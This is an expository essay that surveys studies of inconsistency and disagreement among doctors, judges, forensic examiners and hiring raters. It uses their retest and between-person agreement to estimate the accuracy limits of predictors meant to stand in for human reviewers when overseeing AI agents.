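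The mammogram data contained many wicked cases, meaning ones that most radiologists got wrong, and the radiologists were more consistent where more of them agreed on the wrong answer. Every repeated mammogram was cancer-free, so these cases all involved healthy women whom most radiologists would have recalled. The repeated set therefore included no cancers that most radiologists overlook, which would also be wicked and more dangerous. The spine data had few wicked cases, and the results for them were less conclusive.

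Wicked cases are a particular hazard for predictive oversight, because experts' shared mistakes are easy to predict. If nine in ten radiologists would recall a healthy woman, a good predictor will confidently forecast a recall. The forecast will match the radiologists' judgment even though that judgment is wrong, and asking the same radiologists again would only make their answer look more reliable.

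When a doctor gives two conflicting answers, a natural remedy is to keep the more confident one, but this has the same difficulty. The model predicts that the rule improves accuracy in ordinary cases and reduces it in wicked ones. In the mammogram data, it improved accuracy in ordinary cases but made little difference in wicked ones. In the spine data, it was more accurate than the first answers in ordinary cases but not the second answers, probably because the readers had become more accurate by then. Over all cases, the rule was clearly better than choosing between the two answers at random. It is therefore useful wherever experts are usually right, although nobody can tell in advance which cases are wicked.

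### Eight experts and a tie-breaker

When one doctor's answer is unreliable, the usual solution is to ask a panel. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, assembled eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience. Each examined digital slides of 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had removed on suspicion of melanoma. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (which hasn't yet grown into the deeper skin), nevus (a mole) or something else.

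All eight pathologists agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Kappa was 0.70 overall and 0.73 for invasive melanoma, but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. Kappa can be low simply because a category is rare, but the panel was also unanimous on only ten of the 73 lesions that ended up with the label "non-invasive melanoma". The pathologists had no access to the special stains they could order in ordinary practice, which may have made them disagree more than usual.

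The remaining 72 lesions, 9.1% of the total, had no majority diagnosis. For these the researchers used the diagnosis of the most experienced panel member, whom they identified by years of practice and monthly caseload. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel (28.9% of lesions, compared with a low of 18.8%) and non-invasive melanoma least often (4.7%, compared with a high of 18.6%).

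These habits carried over into the final labels. The tie-breaker called 37 of the 72 disputed lesions (51.4%) invasive and six (8.3%) non-invasive. Where the panel had a majority, it called 22.5% of lesions invasive and 9.3% non-invasive. Disputed lesions may differ from the rest, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tie-breaker overdiagnosed. But 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas no more than 1 mm thick have that label in the "ground truth" because of one person's decision.

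The tie-breaker may have been right about all of them. The study has no independent test to settle the question, and experience is a sensible reason to choose someone. But Haggenmüller and colleagues offer the dataset for AI research, and a model trained on it will learn this pathologist's threshold for the lesions that split the panel. If developers then test the model on labels from the same source, it will score better for having copied that threshold. Choosing the panel member with the lowest rate of invasive diagnoses would probably have changed both the labels and which model scored best.

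The votes also give a rough estimate of how well a predictor could match an individual panel member. Always naming the most popular diagnosis would match at most about 87% of the individual readings. This figure is slightly too high because each reading helps decide which diagnosis is most popular. Predicting each reading from the other seven would match at least 83%. A predictor could therefore score 95% against the final labels, but not against the individual pathologists.

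The panel disagreed more often with diagnoses that the dermatologists had been less sure of. Before each lesion was removed, a dermatologist recorded a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The panel later disagreed with 18% of the diagnoses at the highest level of confidence, 41% at the middle level and 71% at the lowest, although only 14 lesions were in that last group. This link between one doctor's doubt and other doctors' disagreement held even though the dermatologists had examined the skin and the panel had examined slides.

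One hospital's pathologists matched the panel on 94% of lesions, compared with about 82% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital requires two pathologists to examine a lesion before diagnosing melanoma, and it routinely uses extra stains on suspicious lesions. Doctors there also often examine doubtful lesions with a special microscope before surgery. Any of these practices could explain the difference.

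### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

A panel's vote can split because its members consistently disagree with each other or because each member's own judgment varies. To tell which, researchers need both retest agreement and between-person agreement on the same cases.

In the breast biopsy experiment, two pathologists agreed on invasive cancer 89% of the time, compared with 92% when one pathologist read the same slide twice. For atypia, two pathologists gave different diagnoses in 57% of comparisons, and one pathologist reading twice did so in 47%. If a single pathologist read every slide, about four fifths of the disagreement over atypia would therefore remain.

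Melanoma diagnoses show a similar pattern. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* (Elmore, Elder and colleagues, 2018), 118 pathologists read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. For thin invasive melanomas, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 59% of the time and matched another pathologist's 41% of the time. Elmore and colleagues then applied a newer edition of the staging rules to the same readings. This edition no longer uses the number of dividing cells, which pathologists count unreliably, and moves the main thickness boundary from 1.0 mm to 0.8 mm. Under the new rules, pathologists agreed with themselves 64% of the time and with each other 51% of the time.

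Some of that improvement came from regrouping, because the new rules increased the number of melanomas classed as thin from 55 to 70. Over all 116 invasive melanomas, the clearer criteria raised retest agreement only from about 67% to 69%, and between-person agreement from about 55% to 58%. Elmore and colleagues also caution that better agreement with expert opinion isn't necessarily better accuracy, because there is no established method for finding the true diagnosis.

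Doctors disagree more persistently on other medical judgments. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2026), readers scored the quality of pancreas scans. On sharpness, a second reading by the same reader matched the first 87% of the time, but the three pairs of readers agreed on only 51%, 56% and 64% of scans. The readers apparently had fairly stable but different ideas of what counts as sharp.

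The most direct comparison comes from *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015), which turned the records of women who had bled severely after giving birth into short written cases. Thirty obstetricians in the Paris area each worked through four cases step by step and said what they would do. Two cases came from the obstetrician's own patients and two from other obstetricians' patients, but nobody told the participants this. Their final choice of treatment matched the record in 49 of 60 of their own cases (82%) and in 29 of 60 of the others (48%).

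The obstetricians don't seem to have recognised their own patients, although a case they had forgotten could still have influenced them. The researchers had changed identifying details and left at least a year between treatment and test. After the test, they asked each obstetrician to pick the two cases most like ones he or she had managed. One picked all four. The other 29 made 58 picks, of which 28 were their own cases, almost exactly what random guessing would produce.

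Two other features of the experiment would lower the 82%. Between the births and the test, French obstetricians adopted a device that presses on the inside of the womb to stop bleeding, and twenty of the thirty thought their practice had changed. They were also answering a questionnaire rather than handling an emergency. In five cases, the obstetrician had removed the womb at once in real life but tried other treatments first on paper. However, each obstetrician's own cases all came from his or her own hospital, so some of the gap between 82% and 48% may reflect local equipment and rules more than personal habit. Even so, obstetricians disagreed with themselves only about a third as often as they disagreed with each other, compared with four fifths as often for atypia.

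A small pilot study suggests where lasting differences between doctors come from. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, gave eight hospital doctors 45 written cases of possible heart failure, all built from the same eight kinds of information. They estimated how much each kind influenced diagnoses at each rank. The chest X-ray accounted for 43% of the influence among junior doctors, 26% among consultants and 6% among middle-rank doctors, who relied more on lung sounds and a history of heart disease. Doctors who weigh the same information differently will disagree about particular patients every time they see them, which is stable pattern noise.

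Five of the cases appeared twice. The two junior doctors gave the same answers both times, for a kappa of 1, while the three consultants had a kappa of 0.53. Ten repeated answers from two people are weak evidence, and the doctors finished the exercise in about half an hour on average, so they may have noticed the repeats. Still, anyone who relies mainly on one piece of information will find it easy to be consistent, whether or not their decisions are medically sound.

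Seniority doesn't guarantee agreement between doctors either. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Readers in Contrast-Enhanced Harmonic Imaging Endoscopic Ultrasound Interpretation* (2026) compared readers of ultrasound scans from 118 patients with pancreatic masses. Kappa for how the mass took up an injected contrast agent was 0.27 both among trainees and among experts. The experts' kappa for how the agent washed out was −0.22, because they used the categories in systematically different ways.

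### When doctors repeat more than 90% of their calls

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports much better consistency. PD-L1 is a protein on the surface of some tumour cells, and the share of cells that carry it helps to decide which lung cancer patients receive the drug pembrolizumab. Pathologists estimate that share from a stained slide, and the important thresholds are 1% and 50%. In 2016 and 2017, 751 pathologists from around the world took a course in making this estimate. The 301 who attended the two-day version scored 15 of the first day's cases again on the second day, under new identifiers. They put the tumour on the same side of the 1% threshold 95.9% of the time, and of the 50% threshold 91.4% of the time.

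Bänfer and colleagues favour training as the explanation. They work for the company that ran the courses, which the drug's manufacturer sponsored. Their data can't isolate the effect of training, because nobody took the test without it. An earlier experiment that they cite gives reason to doubt their explanation. Ten pathologists scored 60 cases twice, with an hour of training in between. The training made no significant difference, and retest agreement was already about 90% at the lower threshold and 91% at the higher one. A longer course might do more, but when participants in the one-day and two-day courses scored the same 20 cases against the experts' 50% threshold, both groups were right about 85% of the time.

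Clear criteria probably explain more. "What percentage of these tumour cells have a stained membrane?" is a narrower question than "Is this atypia?", and a pathologist can misjudge the percentage badly and still place the tumour on the correct side of a threshold. Tumours close to a threshold were still difficult. The experts had scored one case at 60%, but 48% of the participants placed it below 50%.

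The short gap must also have raised agreement, since some participants would have remembered slides from the day before. But memory alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with atypia. Even if participants had remembered and repeated half of their answers, they would have had to agree with themselves on 83% of the rest to reach 91.4%. The comparison is still loose, because a pathologist chooses between two options at each PD-L1 threshold and among four in the breast biopsy experiment.

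### The implied ceilings

Applying the ceiling formulas to these results gives the following ranges for the highest possible accuracy, with and without knowing which doctor is answering:

| Judgment | Retest agreement | Ceiling, named doctor | Between-person agreement | Ceiling, unnamed doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after a mammogram | 79% | 79–88% | – | – |
| Abnormality in a spine X-ray | 87% | 87–93% | – | – |
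| Breast biopsy: invasive cancer | 92% | 92–96% | 89% | 89–94% |
| Breast biopsy: atypia | 53% | 53–71% | 43% | 43–62% |
| Thin melanoma, newer rules | 64% | 64–79% | 51% | 51–70% |
| Treatment of severe bleeding | 82% | 82–90% | 48% | 48–67% |
| PD-L1 above 1% | 96% | 96–98% | – | – |
| PD-L1 above 50% | 91% | 91–95% | – | – |

The formulas assume independent answers, but the PD-L1 answers were given only one day apart, so those figures are probably too high. The rows for breast biopsies treat each diagnosis as a fixed group of slides. The row for bleeding is based on only 60 comparisons of each kind.

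A predictor that never recalled anyone would match the radiologists on about 70% of the repeated mammograms without looking at them. A predictor can therefore show skill on that task only between this 70% baseline and a ceiling of at most 88%.

The table also indicates when it is worth recording who gave each answer. For severe bleeding, a predictor could reach at least 82% if given the obstetrician's identity, but at most 67% without it. For thin melanoma the two ranges overlap, and identifying the pathologist might add little, because so much of the variation comes from the same pathologist giving different answers on the same case.

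## Law: judges and forensic examiners

Judges, unlike radiologists, almost never see the same case twice, so most of the evidence from law is about disagreement between people. In one very good study, *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett used an exam that Poland sets for people starting a judicial career. Each of 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to sentence the defendant and justify the sentence at length. Their performance affected their career prospects.

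According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison term and 5% a fine. Candidates who chose the same type of punishment often disagreed about the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and fines differed by orders of magnitude. Two candidates picked at random would agree on the type of punishment about 39% of the time. A predictor that didn't know who was answering would do best by always predicting a suspended prison sentence, and it would be right for 54% of candidates.

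Uhl criticizes earlier experiments for collecting "cheap talk". A busy judge with nothing at stake spends five minutes on a short description of an invented crime, so inattention may look like disagreement. The exam rules out that explanation, and because the candidates were at a similar stage of their careers, differences in experience can't explain much of the spread either.

The exam can't show why the candidates disagreed, because each gave one answer about one defendant. A candidate who chose immediate prison might be severe in general (level noise), might take this kind of crime especially seriously (stable pattern noise), or might have chosen differently the next morning (occasion noise). The exam also can't show whether new judges' decisions become more alike with experience.

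### Fifty judges, twenty defendants

An older audit gave experienced judges many cases, but the stakes were lower. In 1974, the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested themselves. For six weeks, 50 judges received five presentence reports a week, each a probation officer's summary of the crime and the offender's background (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). The first 20 reports came from real cases, with names and other identifying facts changed.

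In one extortion and racketeering case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine, with a median of 10 years plus a $50,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. In 12 cases the disagreement went beyond a few outliers, since the sixth most severe sentence included prison and the sixth most lenient did not.

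Partridge and Eldridge took seriously the possibility that judges would be less careful when their sentences had no consequences. A few judges returned sentences that the law didn't allow, which suggests that they took less care than they would in court. But the sentences varied about as much in eight cases of a kind that most of the judges knew well, and also among the 32 judges with more than five years on the federal bench. The 1974 audit gives some reason to think that experience wouldn't have removed the disagreement in Poland. There is also some reason to think, from the Polish exam, that the New York judges would still have disagreed if the stakes had been higher.

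Because each judge had 20 cases, Partridge and Eldridge could also check whether the same judges were always severe. They ranked the 50 judges from most severe (1) to most lenient (50) in each of 13 cases. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three points of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. Only three of the 50 judges were consistently severe or lenient.

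If the ranks in each case had been shuffled at random, about 27 averages would have fallen within three points of the middle, so general severity is hard to detect for most of these judges. But the most severe judge had an average rank of 5.4, far beyond what shuffling would produce. By a rough calculation from the 50 published averages, lasting differences in severity account for about a tenth of the variation in rank. The rest is some mixture of stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

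### Splitting the variance

A national survey of federal judges got a little further with that mixture. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 judges and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders. A card for each gave seven facts, such as the type of crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and the criminal record. The variance in the sentences divided as follows:

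| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Differences between judges' average sentences | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Judges responding differently to particular cases | 34% | 44% | 58% |

The variation in the last row comes entirely from the judges and combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues describe the row as also containing interactions among the facts of the case, but their detailed tables show that the first row already includes all 15 independent comparisons between the 16 cases.

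The average prison term was seven years. The standard deviation was about 2.5 years for judges' general severity and about 3.5 years for the variation in the last row. Level noise is a larger share here than in the 1974 rankings, perhaps because a severe judge adds more years in a serious case, while ranks give serious and minor cases equal weight.

The split also limits how accurately a predictor could forecast sentences. If it knew the case but not the judge, its predictions of prison time could correlate with the actual sentences at no more than about 0.67, the square root of 0.45. If it also knew each judge's average severity, the limit would rise to about 0.81. Knowing the case would barely help it predict the length of supervision, but knowing the judge would help a great deal. These figures are specific to the 16 cards, which Clancy and colleagues built from opposite extremes, such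 as no criminal record or four convictions. In an ordinary caseload the cases would differ less, so the judges would account for a larger share of the variation.

Up to half of the 34% reflects real differences in how judges regard robbery, fraud and repeat offenders, and these differences lasted at least through a 90-minute interview. If the whole 34% were passing inconsistency, each fact on the cards would appear to explain about 2.3 points by chance (34 divided by 15). But judges' differing reactions to the type of crime explained 11.7 points, and their differing reactions to the criminal record explained 4.8. Four other facts explained between 1.0 and 2.3 points each, no more than chance would give. The rest of the 34% could be occasion noise or more specific habits. Clancy and colleagues say they didn't measure how one judge's sentences change over time.

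The U.S. Sentencing Commission similarly concludes from the 1974 audit that some judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others were the reverse. Partridge and Eldridge themselves could not identify such groups of judges when they published, so the 1981 figures are stronger evidence.

### What court records can and can't reveal

Real sentences have consequences, unlike answers about hypothetical cases, but no two real defendants are identical. Researchers therefore study courts that assign cases to judges at random, where each judge in a courthouse should see a similar mix over many cases. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University, applies this method to 873 judges in 159 courthouses, who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half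 of the courthouses, the highest median prison sentence for a judge was at least 16 months longer than the lowest. The judges' medians were identical in seven courthouses and more than 60 months apart in five. In Philadelphia, the medians of 23 judges ranged from zero to 64 months.

The gap between the highest and lowest judge tends to grow with the number of judges, and some of it is due to chance, since TRAC included judges with as few as 50 defendants. TRAC's earlier study, *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* (2012), tested for chance and found statistically significant differences between judges in 95 of 154 courthouses. The comparison also depends on courthouses assigning cases to judges at random, and TRAC warns that some do not. For example, some give retired judges who still hear cases a more specialised role.

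Gaps between judges can grow or shrink when the rules change. Congress set up federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s to reduce differences between judges, and the guidelines had some success while they were binding. In *Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court made them advisory. In the federal court in Massachusetts, the judge's influence on sentence length then doubled. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the more severe judges there gave sentences that were on average more than two years longer than those of the more lenient judges. These figures cover only one district. When TRAC compared its two national studies, nearly a decade apart, it found that some courthouses had moved closer to agreement and others further away, often because the judges had changed.

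All these comparisons detect only level noise. A median over hundreds of defendants hides a judge's particular sympathies and bad days, so two judges with identical medians might disagree about most of the people they sentence. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) estimated from Canadian refugee appeals that judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed about the right decision for 13% of all claimants.

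### Are strict judges always strict?

The cleanest way to separate general strictness from disagreement about particular cases is to have several judges decide the same real case. Ordinary court records rarely allow this because courts don't typically assign several decision-makers to one case, according to *Leniency Designs* (2025). Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026) studies courts that do, using panels of five in two Brazilian courts and the nine justices of the US Supreme Court.

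In BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, Sigstad ranked the judges on each panel by how often they voted with the prosecution. If judges differed only in how strict they were overall, a stricter judge would never vote for leniency while a more lenient colleague voted for the harsher outcome. But among cases on which judges disagreed, this happened in 35% in the São Paulo appeal court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in Brazil's Superior Court, where he had only 76 cases.

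If judges' general strictness had no effect on their votes, a four-to-one split on a five-judge panel would break the order 80% of the time, and a three-to-two split would break it 90% of the time. For nine justices, the rate would be at least 89%. The courts' actual rates are therefore roughly midway between what we would expect if judges differed only in general strictness and what we would expect if strictness had no effect.

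A case counts if it has even one out-of-order pair of judges, so the rates look larger than the disagreement within any one pair. Two São Paulo judges decided 59 cases together and voted the same way in 83% of them. The judge with the stricter reputation voted more harshly in 14% and the other did in 3%, so about four in five of their disagreements matched their reputations. Sigstad also finds that in all but 4% to 11% of cases, the judges who vote for the harsher outcome are, on average, stricter than the rest of the panel.

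Panel members can discuss a case before they vote, so their votes aren't independent the way the Polish candidates' answers were. Each judge still votes only once, so it's impossible to tell from the vote whether a judge who breaks the order has a settled view about that type of case or wavered.

In predictive oversight, adjusting for each reviewer's overall strictness would remove only part of the disagreement in the labels. The predictor would also have to learn which kinds of request each reviewer treats unusually harshly or leniently, which takes many more labels per person.

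### Discretion

Judges' need for discretion is a good reason for different defendants to receive different sentences, but it doesn't explain why judges with the same file reach different sentences. Many lawyers would object to calling all variation in sentencing noise. TRAC cautions that judges need enough discretion to consider every circumstance of a case, that no set of rules can replace this, and that the aim is not to have judges sentence in lockstep. Uhl and Pickett note that Polish law sets wide sentencing ranges so that judges can allow for aggravating and mitigating facts, but that these ranges also leave room to treat identical defendants differently.

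A stronger defence is that judges may reasonably disagree about what punishment is for. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* describes American sentencing before the 1970s as a system in which each judge could adopt a theory of punishment and apply it to the facts. When Clancy and colleagues asked their judges for the main aim of some of their sentences, a majority named the same aim in only four of the 16 cases. A judge who wants to deter other fraudsters will choose a different sentence from one who wants to reform the offender, even if both have understood the case correctly. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each of their 50 judges could have explained his sentences rationally and consistently, though the judges would have given several different explanations.

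These differences between judges are lasting, whether or not they count as errors, so a predictor that is told which judge is deciding can learn them. Discretion is a much weaker defence when a judge would have given the same defendant a different sentence on another day. Neither American audit measured how often that happens, and Partridge and Eldridge excluded it from their definition of disparity.

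### Why researchers rarely test a judge twice

Part of the reason is practical, since a court normally sentences a defendant once and an appeal goes to other judges. Researchers who want a second answer from the same judge must therefore use an invented or disguised case, and a defendant's story is much easier to remember than a mammogram. A long gap reduces the risk that the judge will recognize the case, but it also gives the law time to change. Repeating the Polish exam properly would take each candidate another 390 minutes.

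Uhl and Pickett examined a survey, described by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, that asked members of the public in six Central European countries to choose punishments for a range of crimes, then asked the same people again a year later. Respondents very rarely repeated their first answers. Even those who chose prison both times often changed the term by months or years, but the population average hardly moved. Judges would probably be more consistent, since they know the law and see a full file, and since respondents with less education changed their answers more.

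Uhl and Pickett suggest that people may find a range of punishments acceptable, so that someone who proposes ten years for an assault would not object to eight or twelve. Such a person would look less consistent if asked twice for a single figure than if asked twice whether ten years is acceptable.

### The parole board's lunch

The best-known evidence that judges' decisions shift within a day comes from Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011). Just after a food break, the judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the next break.

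Different prisoners appeared before and after lunch, so the decline is evidence of occasion noise only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. In a reply described by Priceonomics, Keren Weinshall-Margel of the Israeli courts' research division and John Shapard of the US Federal Judicial Center argued that mundane factors explain the pattern. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each group the prisoners without lawyers usually went last. They made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

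Case order matters, but those two averages can't account for the whole decline. If a session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the rate of favourable rulings would fall from about 35% to 15%, not from 65% to zero. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show how scheduling could add to the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long hearing shortly before a break will fill the last slots with quick refusals. This would produce a similar pattern even if judges never got hungry or tired. Fatigue may still have a real effect, but we can't tell from the records how large it is.

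A predictor trained on these records would learn to use the time since the last break, whether fatigue or the timetable caused the decline. This would correctly capture some of the judges' occasion noise if fatigue was the cause, but if it was the timetable, the predictor would start making mistakes as soon as the board heard its cases in a different order.

### Fingerprint examiners, seven months later

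Forensic work is much easier to repeat than sentencing because one pair of fingerprints looks much like another. Discretion also can't excuse inconsistency, since two prints either came from the same finger or did not. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints again, drawn from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind investigators recover from a crime scene, and a print taken from a known person.

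An examiner can conclude that the prints match ("individualization"), that they don't ("exclusion"), or that the evidence is inconclusive. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their individualizations and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive, so the examiners mostly changed their minds about whether they had seen enough to decide, and much less often about whether the prints matched.

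That distinction would matter in overseeing an AI agent. A reviewer who approves a deletion on Monday and asks for more information on Thursday is inconsistent, but less dangerously so than one who forbids it on Thursday. Retest agreement counts the two changes equally. If reviewers could only approve or block an action, they would also have to choose one even when unsure, which could make them look more contradictory than the fingerprint examiners.

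Examiners choose among three options and give the same answer on retest about 90% of the time, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting a named examiner's answers is between 90% and 95%. The figure is similar for pathologists judging whether a tumour passes the 50% threshold for PD-L1, although they had only a day between readings.

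## Hiring: interviewers and managers

Employers often send one candidate to several interviewers, but courts rarely ask two judges to decide the same case separately, so there is much more evidence on how well interviewers agree than on how well judges do. *Employment interview reliability* (Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 reliability estimates with a total sample of 32,428. The average reliability of interviewers' ratings was 0.74 when they sat together on a panel and 0.44 when they held separate interviews.

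Huffcutt and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Random response error is momentary, as when a candidate misunderstands a question or an interviewer misses part of an answer. Transient error lasts longer, so a candidate who slept badly may do worse all day. Conspect error is the difference between interviewers' judgments of the same answers.

Members of a panel watch the same candidate give the same answers on the same day. If the candidate slept badly, the panel's ratings all fall together, and the drop counts as agreement. In separate interviews, the candidate may be tired for one and alert for the other, so all three kinds of error lower the reliability. *Employment Interview Reliability* advises employers not to judge their interviews by estimates that leave out any of the three.

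If both averages describe the same kind of candidate and interview, a rough calculation splits the variance in a rating into three parts: 44% would carry over to a new interview with someone else, 30% would belong to that one interview and affect the whole panel, and 26% would be particular to one panel member. A bigger panel averages out only the 26%, so its reliability can never exceed 0.44/0.74, or 0.59. The average of four separate interviews would reach 0.76. The exact figures are uncertain, because the two averages come from different studies and panel members may pick up on each other's reactions. The same problem could affect AI oversight, since five reviewers who all read one misleading summary of what an AI agent did may agree only because they share the summary.

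### What structure changes

Texas Wesleyan University's *Predictors Where Uncertainty Surrounds the Constructs* defines a structured interview as one in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by the same criteria. Research reviews agree that structure improves both the reliability of interview scores and their validity, meaning their correlation with later job performance. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) quote a 1997 review that found few conclusions in 80 years of interview research had wider support than this one.

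Huffcutt (1992), in *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, found that validity rose and then fell as interviews became more standardized. Scoring candidates on several defined criteria seemed to work better than giving one overall mark or a separate mark for every answer.

Validity was also higher when the same interviewer or panel saw every applicant. This makes sense because a strict interviewer who sees everyone lowers all the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Using one interviewer therefore removes the effect of level noise on the ranking, but that interviewer's stable pattern noise remains and is harder to notice. Huffcutt and colleagues found lower reliability than they had expected when different people conducted highly structured interviews separately.

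### The candidate who came before

Interviewers' ratings also depend on which candidates they have just seen. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) studied interviews from two selection processes in Germany. About 29,000 were for a government-funded grant programme for students, in which each interviewer saw 12 candidates over two days. About 8,000 were at a consulting company, where trained interviewers typically saw three candidates a day and rated them by a highly standardized procedure.

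The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random, so this study avoids the problem with the Israeli parole hearings, where the order of cases was related to their merits. Three people also rated each candidate, so when Radbruch and Schiprowski studied one interviewer's rating, they could estimate the candidate's quality from the other two ratings.

A strong candidate lowered the rating of the next one. In the grant programme, the effect was about 25% as large as that of an equal drop in the next candidate's own quality, and at the company it was about 45% as large. In the grant programme, where 37% of interviews ended in a "yes" vote, candidates who followed a "yes" were about 15% less likely to get one, a difference of roughly 6 percentage points. At the company, where 30% of interviews ended in a "yes", they were 40% less likely, a difference of roughly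 12 points.

Radbruch and Schiprowski think that interviewers compare each candidate with the ones who come to mind most easily. In line with this, the effect was stronger when consecutive candidates were similar, for example in gender or field of study, and weaker after a longer break. It also weakened as interviewers saw more candidates in the same round, but experience from earlier rounds didn't reduce it. The grant programme gave interviewers information to counter the effect, but this didn't work.

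Nobody interviewed the same candidate twice, but because the order was close to random, the previous candidate's effect on ratings is good evidence of occasion noise. This effect is only a small part of the total noise. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the previous candidate's measured quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because quality was measured by two other people's ratings, which are themselves noisy. Even so, when the previous candidate in one of a candidate's two interviews had one more "yes", the candidate's chance of final success fell by about 20%. If people review an AI agent's requests one after another, a mildly risky request might similarly look harmless after a reckless one.

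In the same data, the interviewers agreed little with each other. Each rating correlated with the average of the candidate's other two at only 0.36 in the grant programme and 0.25 at the company. If all three ratings are equally reliable, the reliability of a single rating is about 0.29 in the grant programme and 0.19 at the company. Both figures are far below 0.44, even though the company trained its interviewers and standardized its ratings. This is probably because both organisations had already screened out weaker applicants, so the remaining candidates were more alike, which lowers reliability.

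### Reading the same application

People who rate written job applications agree about as much as people who interview the same applicant separately, even though an applicant's interview performance can vary from day to day. Martinková, Goldhaber and Erosheva (2018), in *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, studied real applications for teaching jobs in Spokane, Washington. School staff scored CVs, cover letters and references on nine criteria, for a total of up to 54 points. The data include 3,474 scores that 137 raters gave to 1,090 applicants. The reliability of one rater's total was 0.51 for applicants who had already taught or trained in the district and 0.42 for outsiders.

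Across all applicants, about 46% of the variance in the totals came from the applicants and the schools they applied to, including how well each applicant fitted the school. Another 20% came from differences in how severe raters were overall. The rest was a mix of raters' reactions to particular applicants and passing inconsistency. The variance in American federal judges' prison sentences in the 1981 survey split almost identically. The close match is partly luck, but in both settings less than half of the variation came from the case being judged.

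Ratings of applicants from outside the district were less reliable, partly because these applicants differed less from one another and partly because raters disagreed more about them. Martinková and colleagues suggest that people who write references for outside applicants may not know what the district wants. Some of the scores were up to five years apart, so part of the apparent noise may be real change in the applicants.

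With three raters, reliability would rise to 0.76 for insiders and 0.68 for outsiders, but the benefit for hiring would be modest. The correlation between an applicant's total score and their pupils' later progress in mathematics would rise from 0.17 to about 0.20, and even perfectly reliable totals would raise it only to about 0.25. The scores therefore miss most of what determines a teacher's measured results, and adding raters would not change that.

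Clearer criteria can also help. In *Finding the right candidate* (Fisher, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), experts at an American medical centre sorted 300 CVs, in batches of 50, into four levels of research coordinator or "not qualified". They had no guidelines for the first batch and agreed little on it, so they discussed their differences and wrote rules, such as which jobs teach transferable skills. By the end, their agreement was good or very good for every category except the second level, where they struggled to work out how many months of experience each person had. The improvement was probably smaller than it looked, because the final test reused the first batch, which the original raters had already discussed.

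Recruiters can also seem consistent because they have seen a machine's answer first. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a language model matched 924 of the 927 judgments that recruiters recorded about how well CVs fitted vacancies. But the recruiters saw the deployed system's prediction before recording their judgments and could simply confirm it. The paper rightly does not treat the 99.7% agreement as a measure of accuracy against independent human judgment.

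### Managers' ratings and the 0.52 dispute

To find out whether a hiring method works, psychologists usually compare its scores with managers' later ratings of the people hired. These ratings are noisy too. In 1996, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined 40 samples covering 14,650 employees and estimated the reliability of a single manager's rating at 0.52. Researchers have used this figure ever since.

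The 1996 analysis also found that one manager's ratings of the same staff at two times correlated at 0.81. Managers therefore seem to have fairly stable views that differ from their colleagues', as did the French obstetricians who treated severe bleeding. By Spearman's limit, a predictor could reach a correlation of at most 0.90 with the ratings of a known manager, but only 0.72 with those of an unknown one. Managers may have remembered their earlier ratings, which would inflate the 0.81 and therefore the 0.90.

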